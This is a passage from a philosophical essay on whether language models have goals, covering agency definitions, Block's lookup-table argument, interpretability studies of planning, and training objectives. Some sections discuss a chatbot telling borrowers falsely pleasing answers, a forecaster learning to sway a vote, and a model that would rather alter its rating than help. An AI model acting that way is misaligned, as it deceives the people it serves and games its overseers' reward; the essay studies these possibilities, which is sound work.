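If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left after enough trials to notice the change. It will also switch sides if the cheese stays in place but the mouse slips on the ice three times out of four.

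A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses only as a means. The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The marble fails this test. If someone builds a low ridge partway down the bowl, the marble still rolls downhill and gets stuck behind the ridge.

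### Three ways to tell a frozen chatbot

Suppose the help-desk chatbot refers borrowers with late books to the staff, and this usually gets the books back. Then the staff move to an office across town, and the borrowers it refers stop going, so the same reply no longer usually gets the books back.

If nobody tells the chatbot, it will keep referring people. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by their definition, because it is frozen and won't adapt to such a change. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder.

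If the developer instead retrained the chatbot and rewarded it for returned books, it would probably stop referring people. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent for this reason. They also count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

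In the comments on a blog post also titled *Discovering Agents*, one of the paper's authors extended this to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The same author hoped to define "proper agents", which don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

If we count the process that created a thing as part of the system, the thing can easily be part of an agent. Even the rock is part of one if a plumber chose it to block the pipe. Counting that process also doesn't help the librarian learn what the chatbot aims at, because retraining shows what the training process responds to, and the chatbot it produces may aim at something else.

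The librarian can instead leave the weights alone and add another note to the hidden instructions, saying that the staff have moved and that borrowers referred to them now keep their books. The chatbot may then start telling borrowers about their fines itself. The 2022 paper's remarks about frozen policies do not settle this case. In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, say that adaptation comes in degrees. They use Dennett's scale, which runs from adapting by evolution, through experience and planning, to learning from others. They think language models are probably at the top of this scale, partly because users can teach them things in the prompt.

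One proposed example of a model with a goal is a model that adapts its answers to the user's political views, which it may do to please the user. But a model that repeats whatever opinions it finds in the prompt would do the same. If the prompt also says that the user wants someone to argue with, only the model that aims to please should disagree with the user.

### Whether a note changes the policy

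The chatbot's policy specifies how it responds to every possible history, so the librarian's note doesn't change the policy. This may seem like a reason to deny that the chatbot adapts.

But the same reasoning would apply to people. A complete description of a library assistant would already cover what she would do after every possible series of experiences, including hearing that her colleagues had moved, so hearing the news wouldn't change that description either. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless count humans as agents because they usually adapt when someone informs them of a change, and they point out that it is easy to inform people in ordinary language. The librarian's note informs the chatbot in the same way. The assistant will remember the news, whereas the software has to put the note into every conversation, but this difference affects how long the adaptation lasts rather than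 whether it happens.

The difficulty comes from a distinction in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics between ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, and "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. A system is an agent only if its policy responds to changes in mechanisms. In the paper that introduced MEG, MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing settles which variables are mechanisms. Whether the mouse counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the researcher labels any variables as mechanisms. Likewise, the chatbot is an agent if we treat the librarian's note as reporting a change in mechanism and the replies change accordingly, but if we treat the note as ordinary input, the chatbot's policy is frozen and it isn't an agent.

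In the comments on the blog post, the author replied that repetition provides a natural division. If the mouse plays the same game many times, the mechanisms are whatever stays the same between rounds. By that standard, an office move that affects the next thousand borrowers is a change in mechanism, and a chatbot that changes its replies to all of them because of the note has adapted to the move. This seems the better way to apply the criterion, because otherwise we would have to treat the chatbot and the library assistant differently for no good reason.

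### From fixed responses to no goal

We can now set out the argument from fixed responses:

1. A system with a goal changes what it does when it meets an obstacle.
2. A frozen chatbot's responses are fixed.
3. So it can't change what it does, and it has no goal.

The argument rests on a confusion between two kinds of change: responding differently to a different situation, and coming to respond differently to the same situation. Fixed responses rule out only the second kind, and getting round an obstacle requires only the first, because a situation with an obstacle is different from one without.

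A robot in a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7, could follow a fixed rule with one entry for each square. The rule tells it to move right on squares 1 to 3, stay on square 4, and move left on squares 5 to 7. The robot would have plasticity, because it would reach square 4 from anywhere in the corridor, and persistence, because if someone pushed it away, it would follow the entry for its new square and come back.

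Now suppose that the robot can see only its starting square and must choose all its moves in advance. From square 1, it plans three moves to the right. It still reaches square 4 from every starting point, so its behaviour is plastic. But if someone pushes it back one square after its second move, it finishes on square 3 and stays there. Its rule is as fixed as before, but it has lost its persistence because it no longer receives input about where its moves have taken it.

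Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake in the same position. It may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to reach its muscles and correct the movement. They still count the strike as purposeful, because signals from the frog directed it before it began. They also deny that purpose is opposed to determinism, since systems can be deterministic with or without feedback.

A reply to a single question resembles the snake's strike. The chatbot can allow for an obstacle mentioned in its context, for example by using simple words for a borrower who says he reads little English, but not for one that appears only after it has replied. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, but these added tokens record only what it has written, not how the words have affected anyone.

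If the borrower writes back to ask whether he can leave his wallet at home, his message shows that he misunderstood the previous reply. The same frozen policy can then produce a correction. The water company's program cannot make such corrections, because each complaint arrives without any information about what happened to the last one.

In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit discusses the paper *Predictive Minds*. It compares language models with active inference, a theory of agency in living things that began in neuroscience. The paper concludes that language models largely fit the theory but lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. That is a claim about the models' inputs, and it would hold whether or not their weights were frozen.

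Changes in a system's weights wouldn't show that it has a goal either. If the chatbot's weights drifted at random, its replies to the same question would change from week to week without serving any goal.

### Testing a system that gets one turn

Biehl (2018) suggests in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that we can see goal-directed behaviour only by following a system's actions and perceptions over time. That is true of persistence, but we can test plasticity without following the system over time. The librarian can start a hundred separate conversations, give each a different obstacle, and check whether the replies would all lead to the same result. The chatbot doesn't need to remember the other conversations for this test to work.

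Such tests may also correct a weakness in MEG, which scores a system only in the situations where it has been observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment could separate a real goal from one that merely fits behaviour in normal conditions. Predictions about how a system will act after such a change may be modest. Bellot and colleagues call a system "weakly predictable" in a changed environment if an observer can show that at least one action would be worse for its goal than another. At the help desk, an observer might know that the chatbot won't refer borrowers to the distant office, but not what it will say instead.

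*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise goals. The corridor robot would be hard to classify, because it returns to square 4 after every push, but its rule doesn't store the destination separately from the moves that lead there. To send it to square 5 instead, someone would have to change the rule's entries for both squares 4 and 5.

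## Whether it matters how the outputs are computed

The corridor robot's rule is a lookup table with seven entries. An engineer could build a second robot that stores the number 4, compares it with the number of its current square, and moves to reduce the difference. Both robots would make the same moves from every square, but only the second has a single stored number that the engineer could change to send it somewhere else. Whether this distinction matters for having a goal is part of an older dispute about whether behaviour alone can show that a system has a mind.

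### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a team that writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. To make the replies convincing, the team might model them on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

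A simple machine then stores the list. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It can reply sensibly to anything the user types for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows:

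1. A machine could be able to reply sensibly to anything just by looking up stored conversations.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. So being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever. His conclusion, which he calls psychologism, requires only that some processes, such as looking up replies, don't count as intelligent. He accepts that Martians with internal processes very different from ours could be intelligent. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own intelligence.

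### The table's size and its makers

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the ability to reply sensibly, any machine with that ability would be intelligent, including one that could exist only under different laws of physics.

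Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how the system produces its replies. He adds that human brains may not avoid exponential growth either, and may only postpone it for long enough.

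The objection from size is also weaker for a narrow system. Suppose borrowers can send the library's help desk only 1,000 different messages, and no more than two in one conversation. With the temperature at zero, the chatbot has one reply to each of the 1,000 opening messages and one to each of the 1,000,000 possible pairs. The library could run the chatbot on all of these, record which of the four replies it gives, and store the results in a table of about 250 kilobytes. It could then answer from the table instead of the network, and borrowers would get exactly the same replies.

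Models that handle open conversation can't work like Block's table, which looks up every reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to memorise and also produce text that isn't in their training data. The size of Block's table is therefore good evidence that these models do something other than look up replies, though it doesn't refute his argument.

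Another objection is that if the table's intelligence belongs to its programmers, then the intelligence of any machine that people design belongs to its designers. Block replies that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, just as children are, even though their parents did much to make them so. But when the table produces a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of it. Block would still deny that the table was intelligent even if it had no programmers and came into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple.

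Interpretationists, who attribute minds on the basis of behaviour, can instead accept that the machine has a mind. Block describes philosophers who take a similar view of a friend whose head turns out to contain a crowd of tiny people imitating the workings of a mind. They say the discovery shouldn't make anyone think less of the friend's intelligence, because it doesn't change what he does or would do. This conclusion about the machine may be reasonable or may refute interpretationism, depending on how much weight we give the intuition that a lookup table can't think.

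### From intelligence to goals

Block holds that his machine has no mental states, so he would deny that it has desires. But having a goal may require less than having intelligence. Dennett was willing to ascribe a desire to a thermostat, which is at least as simple as the table. If the library's chatbot favours replies that borrowers hope to hear, the table copied from it does too, and the librarian can predict both by ascribing a desire to please. Both also get the same MEG score, because MEG depends only on the policy.

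Block takes an argument from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that what a person does depends on how her desires work together with her beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if she thinks it is axle grease, or if she would rather not owe anyone a favour. The table seems to lack this kind of interaction.

If the library abolished fines, a chatbot with a desire to answer correctly could change hundreds of replies because one of its beliefs had changed. A larger table could list the right replies under both sets of rules, but nothing in it would correspond to the changed belief or the unchanged desire.

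Interpretationists also have a reason to care where a table came from. Suppose the first 500 entries in the library's table favour what borrowers hope to hear. If the library copied the table from the chatbot, we have reason to expect the same of the next entry, because one network produced them all. If someone filled in the table with random numbers, the first 500 entries favour borrowers' hopes by chance, and we have no reason to expect that the next one will. So even if only behaviour determines whether a system has a goal, knowing how the system produces its behaviour can help us predict whether a pattern will continue.

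### What a desire has to do inside a system

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents something and plays the causal role of a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations, and Othello-GPT is one of their main examples.

Li and colleagues trained this network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small separate programs that read a network's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a probe might have learned to work out the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never did so. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the colour of a square. The network's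 predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the network was using the information the probes had found.

A state that represents the board is more like a belief than a desire. At the help desk, even a state that represents what the borrower hopes to hear wouldn't be a desire to please him, because a chatbot that aims to answer correctly could use the same information to break bad news gently. An engineer could test which aim the chatbot has by editing that state to represent a borrower who hopes to hear that he owes a fine. A chatbot that aims to please should then tell him that he owes one, whatever the rules say, while one that aims to answer correctly should change only its tone.

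Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability applies here too. If a slight change of wording changes what a representation does, it is doubtful that the representation plays the role of a belief or desire at all. But they suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied outputs. For example, a chatbot that tells one borrower that library fines are fair and another that they are outrageous may be trying to please both. They think representationalists will settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model, whereas the behavioural evidence is limited.

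Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's view that a system has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and acquires a coherent set of them through learning. A chatbot could pass the engineer's test without meeting these conditions.

### Search and rules of thumb

In AI safety, the debate about internal processes has often been about optimisation rather than desire. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser. A help-desk chatbot of this kind would consider several replies to the borrower with the late book, estimate how much each would please him, and choose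 the one with the highest estimate.

Read literally, the definition may cover too much. At a temperature of zero, any chatbot picks the token with the highest score, but these scores only indicate which token it will produce, much as Shah's utility function does. For the definition to be informative, the objective has to concern something other than the choice itself, such as how the borrower will react.

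Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try many candidates, compare them and discard the bad ones. A control process has to steer a single course of events as it happens. A thermostat is a controller, because it can't heat the same room in two ways and keep the better result. A chess program that compares possible moves before playing one uses selection to decide how to control the game.

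A chatbot that writes freely is in some ways a controller, because the usual loop adds tokens and never deletes them. But a model that writes out its reasoning can draft several answers in that reasoning and reject all but one. It is harder to find out whether a network also compares candidates while computing a single token.

A network may do its task well without searching. Later studies of Othello-GPT, which Millière and Buckner summarise, suggest that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable prediction. There is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win. Similarly, a chatbot might please borrowers by following rules such as "sound reassuring when someone asks about money". On familiar questions, it could give the same replies as a chatbot that searches for the most pleasing answer.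 The two chatbots would be more likely to differ on a question that none of the rules fits, because a search could still find a pleasing reply.

### Networks that look ahead in games

Games are convenient for studying internal search because researchers can work out which future moves a good player should consider. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network behind the program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers also found that activations on the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on which current move the network chose.

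In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They found internal representations of the routes along which the network would push the boxes, and they could change what it did by editing them. The network formed its plans in a way that resembled searching forwards and backwards at once, although nobody had programmed it to search.

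These results show that training can produce something close to what Hubinger and colleagues describe. But both networks learned from tasks in which a move's value depends on what happens many moves later. Predicting text doesn't reward looking ahead so directly, so drawing the same conclusion about language models would require separate evidence.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model can complete a rhyming couplet. It can improvise, writing the second line one token at a time and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it can plan, choosing the last word first and then writing a line that leads to it.

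Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an approximate copy of the network to trace how it reached the last word, using 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

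The researchers then changed these features in the original model:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that led to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added "green", the ending changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" earlier in the line, so they affected the route as well as the ending.
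- When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

In one of these poems, the first line ended with "light". The model worked towards the added word, "green", and ended the next line with it, even though this spoiled the rhyme. The edit may have overridden whatever normally makes the lines rhyme, but the result suggests that a planned word can guide a line even when it doesn't provide the rhyme for which the model would normally choose it.

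Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They didn't identify a step that scores complete lines against an objective, though the two active candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", look like the beginnings of a selection process.

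### How much smaller models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activations is not enough, because a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that model doesn't need to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in the network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activations from another poem changes the rhyme.

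Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the model needs to write "an" first. The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, models that had succeeded did worse on the "an" cases. When they multiplied those features by five, models that had failed did much better.

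The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers could switch the larger models to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases by editing features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models seemed to write most of the line, detect that the end was near, and only then look back for the sound they had to match.

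*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning than Hanna and Ameisen do. It tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering their activations changed both the goal word and the words leading to it. Different methods may explain part of the difference. *What's the plan?* steered with average differences between sets of activations, while Hanna and Ameisen edited individual rhyme features and say that their way of finding these features missed some.

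Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning mechanism that worked across tasks. They suggest that a model learns to plan for "an" before it learns to plan for couplets because choosing "an" correctly does more to reduce its errors in training. They also think pretraining may discourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is given the correct "an" anyway, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text the model writes itself could create more pressure to plan. Their models are small by the standards of 2026, and planning increased with size, so the largest models may plan more than these did.

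### Plans that end with the reply

In the couplet about the carrot, the plan to end the line with "rabbit" guided the six words before it and had no further use once the model had written "rabbit". The plan is good evidence for something like a short-lived intention, because it was an internal state with identifiable content that steered the earlier words toward a particular ending. But the model was writing a couplet only because the prompt asked for one, and the plan doesn't show that the model has a goal of writing poetry in other conversations.

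Even if the help-desk chatbot plans its words, the reason for the plan may be unclear. Suppose the software lets it write freely, and an engineer finds that features for "nothing" are active before it tells the borrower with the late book, "You'll be glad to hear that you owe nothing." A desire to please him could have produced that plan, but so could a mistaken belief that the library has no fines. To tell which, the engineer would have to trace what led to the choice of "nothing", then check whether the same process favours other welcome words in other conversations. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, when a hidden goal doesn't show up in any single word.

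If a system carries nothing over between conversations, a plan can't last from one to the next, and any lasting desire would have to depend on the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction about beliefs, between representations stored in the weights and those active while the model processes a prompt. A lasting desire to please would be something in the weights that produces the same kind of active state whenever the truth is unwelcome, much as a person keeps her desires while asleep. An engineer could look for it by suppressing the same pattern of activations in a hundred separate conversations and checking whether the chatbot starts telling late borrowers about their fines.

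Even if she found no planning, the chatbot might have such a desire. It could tell every late borrower what he hopes to hear by favouring the more welcome word at each step, without representing how the sentence will end.

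## Whether the training objective is the model's goal

Any lasting desire that a chatbot has depends on weights that training set, so it is tempting to look for the chatbot's goal in its training objective, the quantity that training adjusted the weights to improve. In pretraining, that quantity measures how well the network predicts text. For each token, the training software computes a loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

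The loss is 0.22 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 80%, and 4.6 if it gave that token only 1%. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a huge amount of text, and people often conclude from this that a language model's goal is to predict the next word.

### Four readings

"Its goal is to predict the next word" could mean any of these:

- The designers wanted a system that predicts the next word.
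- Training selected the weights for predicting the next word.
- The model's outputs achieve good predictions of the next word.
- The model would bring about good predictions if it could act otherwise, for example by making the text easier to predict.

The claim about the designers is mostly false for the library's help-desk chatbot. Its developer wanted a product that answers questions, and good predictions were a means of getting one. The claim about training is true of pretraining almost by definition. The claim about outputs is true when someone runs a well-trained network on existing text and scores its predictions. But when the chatbot writes to a borrower, no existing text determines the next word, so its reply can't be a correct or incorrect prediction.

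The claim about what the model would bring about is closest to what we mean when we say a person has a goal. Someone who wants to stay dry will open an umbrella, or wait under a roof if she has no umbrella. None of the other three claims implies that a language model would similarly switch to another way of predicting words well if the first were unavailable.

### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticises a definition that fails to distinguish some of these claims. The definition counts a system as optimising a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A lid screwed onto a bottle of water meets this definition, because without the lid the water would probably evaporate or spill. But the lid is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimising.

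We could exclude the lid by requiring that a system be easier to describe as an optimiser than as a mechanism. But this would not exclude Filan's other example, his liver. The liver is hard to describe mechanically, and without it he couldn't earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

A language model raises the same problem as the lid. Replacing its weights with random numbers would make its predictions useless, so the definition counts it as optimising prediction, but the training algorithm may have done all the optimising.

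In the comments on Filan's post, one reader imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. If nobody touched the bottle, it would do no better than an ordinary cap. If someone tried to take it off, only the super-intelligent cap would find a way to stop them. The two caps therefore differ in what they would do in other circumstances. Filan hoped for a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could check an algorithm before running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition.

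He also found that the definition fails in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses a kind of example from ethics to describe real optimisers that make no difference to the result. At the help desk, staff might correct any mistakes in the chatbot's replies before they go out. Borrowers would then learn the truth whatever the chatbot wrote, but the chatbot could still be aiming to tell it to them.

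### A prediction task and a predictor

A well-known argument for calling language models predictors starts from how hard their training task is. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues against the idea that a model trained on human text can become only as intelligent as the people who wrote it. He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but to predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is much harder. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a detailed understanding of that person.

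In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do, and that GPTs are predictors. A commenter objected, it seems rightly, that the post supports a different claim, that the training task is a prediction task. The list of primes shows that pretraining would keep favouring better predictions even if a model surpassed human abilities, but it doesn't show whether the resulting network would do anything to get better predictions apart from computing them.

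*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses evolution to distinguish the training objective from the model's goal. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem needn't be thinking about either, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. The essay adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, human brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, but we don't conclude from this that people want only to predict their sensations.

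The analogy shows that selecting for a result needn't produce a desire for it. But sometimes it does, as it has in the many people who want children. So we have to find out separately whether pretraining has given a network a desire to predict.

### What training makes a state for

Training may determine the functions of a network's parts even if it doesn't determine the network's goals. Cappelen and Dever's comparison between training and natural selection draws on a common view of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who explain mental content by functions usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If training is similar enough to natural selection, then a language model's weights, and the internal states they produce, have the function of doing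 whatever lowered the loss.

Something that has a function can succeed or fail at it. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, and so has a state in the network that no longer helps the network predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the comparison between training and natural selection. They note that mutations are random while training adjusts weights to reduce loss, but they don't think this matters, because both processes create a difference between normal and abnormal functioning.

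The comparison is harder to defend on the stricter theory of functions that *Functions and Populations* (2024) revises. On that theory, a trait's function is an activity that helped the trait persist or reproduce better than others in a population whose members affect one another's chances. Training usually adjusts one network rather than choosing among rivals, so someone who holds this theory would have to find a population inside the network, perhaps of connections that compete to influence the output. Other theories don't require a population. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, for example, counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection.

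It is also unclear whether these functions concern the world or only text. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs in the chatbot's network whenever a book is overdue. Its function might be to track overdue books, or only to track which words tend to follow "three weeks late". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that states in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people believe. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that fine-tuning on human preferences can give a model's states functions that involve the world, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains.

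### Functions without goals

A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart doesn't have that as a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what kind of history gives a system a goal as well as a function. His answer depends on the difference between supervised learning, in which the training software supplies the correct output for each input, and reinforcement learning, in which the system receives only a reward and its outputs affect which inputs it gets next.

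AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by supervised learning. It has the function of labelling images, but Butlin sees no goal that it pursues. He contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. In a game, a move that gains no points may lead to a position where many points are available. DQN can learn to make such moves because its training passes credit backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. After each action, the software calculates:

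error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(now) is its earlier estimate of the total reward that would follow from its action. Q(next) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a chatbot that learns this way asks a borrower which branch he uses. The question earns nothing, but the borrower's reply lets the chatbot give a correct answer worth 1 point. With γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0 for asking, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Training therefore raises the estimate, and the chatbot asks the question more often because the reply lets it answer correctly.

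Butlin calls outputs of this kind instrumental. He thinks a system is an agent only if it learned to produce outputs through a process that was sensitive to how those outputs affected its later inputs. Pretraining isn't such a process, because the text already exists and the network's predictions can't change it. A pretrained model may also ask borrowers which branch they use, but only because people in its training text ask such questions.

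On this view, freezing a system's weights doesn't remove its goals, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But if an engineer used supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's moves exactly, the copy wouldn't be an agent. Interpretationists would disagree, because the copy has the same policy as the original. They would make the same argument about a table copied from the help-desk chatbot.

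### A forecast that makes itself true

The most direct test of whether a system aims at good predictions is to let its predictions influence what it predicts. Suppose a language model writes a reading group's newsletter. Each month, the members choose between two novels by vote, and the newsletter forecasts the first novel's share of the vote. If it forecasts 50%, the members follow their own tastes and split evenly. If it forecasts 95%, most members assume the first novel will win, and 95% vote for it.

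Both forecasts come true, so a model that only aims to report accurately has no reason to prefer either. A model that aims to make votes easy to predict does have a reason. We can calculate the average loss per vote for each forecast:

- Forecast of 50%: −ln 0.5 = 0.69
- Forecast of 95%: −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) = 0.20

The model's training determines which forecast it is likely to give:

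- If it learns from an archive of old votes, a forecast can't change the result. Forecasting 95% for a vote that split evenly just raises the loss, so training favours accurate reports.
- If it learns from live votes and the software moves each forecast towards the actual result, a forecast of 50% produces a 50% vote and nothing changes. The model might end up at 95% by accident, but the training doesn't push it there.
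- If it tries different forecasts on live votes and receives more reward for a lower loss, the 95% forecasts earn more and become more common. This kind of training favours a model that influences the vote.

Pretraining selects for accurate predictions of text that already exists. A network that aimed to make future text more predictable would gain no advantage from doing so, and even someone who takes the training objective to be the model's goal should not assume that the goal includes this aim. Developers could still favour a network with that aim by accident if they tested several versions on live users and kept the one with the lowest loss.

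The example also raises a difficulty for Butlin, who says that systems that learn to choose among options with different rewards generally aren't agents if their choices don't change the situation they face next. If each vote is a separate problem, the model that learned to forecast 95% would fail this test. Yet it has learned to exploit its influence on the members, which looks more like pursuing a goal than AlexNet's labelling does.

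### What ratings and rewards change

When a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on human ratings, the training no longer selects only for good predictions. It rewards replies that raters prefer, and it commonly also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. *IR³* uses a formula to infer rewards from changes in a model's probabilities. The same formula also gives the changes in probabilities from the rewards, with β as the strength of the penalty.

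Suppose the pretrained model gives the borrower with the late book the correct answer half the time and the welcome answer the other half, and raters score the welcome answer one point higher. With β at 1, the policy that does best overall gives the welcome answer 73% of the time, and a weaker penalty would raise that figure. The result depends on both what people tend to write and what raters like, so neither "predict the next word" nor "please the raters" describes the whole objective.

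A reply that pleases a borrower can also displease the raters. If a reply falsely tells a borrower he owes nothing, a rater who knows the library's rules may mark it down, and the training would then favour the correct answer.

Fine-tuning with rewards can also reinforce the beginning of a reply for leading to a good ending, when the developer rewards whole replies that the model has written itself. If replies that open with "Unfortunately" tend to get low ratings, the model will use that opening less often, even if nothing is wrong with the word. This training brings the model closer to being an agent by Butlin's criterion, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.

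If raters score a chatbot's replies one at a time, it may have learned to choose opening words that lead to a good reply without learning to choose replies that improve the rest of the conversation.

### Whether reward becomes the target

Some AI safety researchers object to the common description of a system trained by reinforcement learning as trying to maximise its reward. They argue that this confuses a signal in the training process with something the trained system cares about. On their account, reward is more like a tool that shapes the network. When a reply earns a reward, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations produced the reply. At the help desk, these computations might find the rule about fines or select reassuring words, and they needn't represent the reward at all.

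To make the claim testable, we can define a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A chatbot trained on ratings would be a reward optimiser if it would rather change its recorded rating than help a borrower. The researchers give two main reasons not to expect this result by default:

- Training can only strengthen computations that occur. If the network never chooses a reply because of the rating, there is no such motive to strengthen.
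- Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets rewards only for reaching a red door, training favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek rewards.

Critics reply that the argument is too general. Reinforcement learning can produce a network that plans, and that planning might aim at reward even if the training algorithm does no planning. The point about which computations occur is also weaker for language models, because pretraining has already taught them what rewards and graders are. A model may well reason about its grader early in reinforcement learning, and training can then strengthen that reasoning.

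The argument still shows that we can't infer a desire for reward from the training method alone. We need experiments to find out whether a particular model has acquired one.

### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

Discussions of how a language model could move from predicting text to pursuing goals have identified five main routes. Some are now routine, while others remain partly speculative:

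- The model imitates someone who pursues goals. Chatbots do this whenever they write as a helpful assistant would, although it is a further question whether the goal belongs to the network or to the assistant it portrays.
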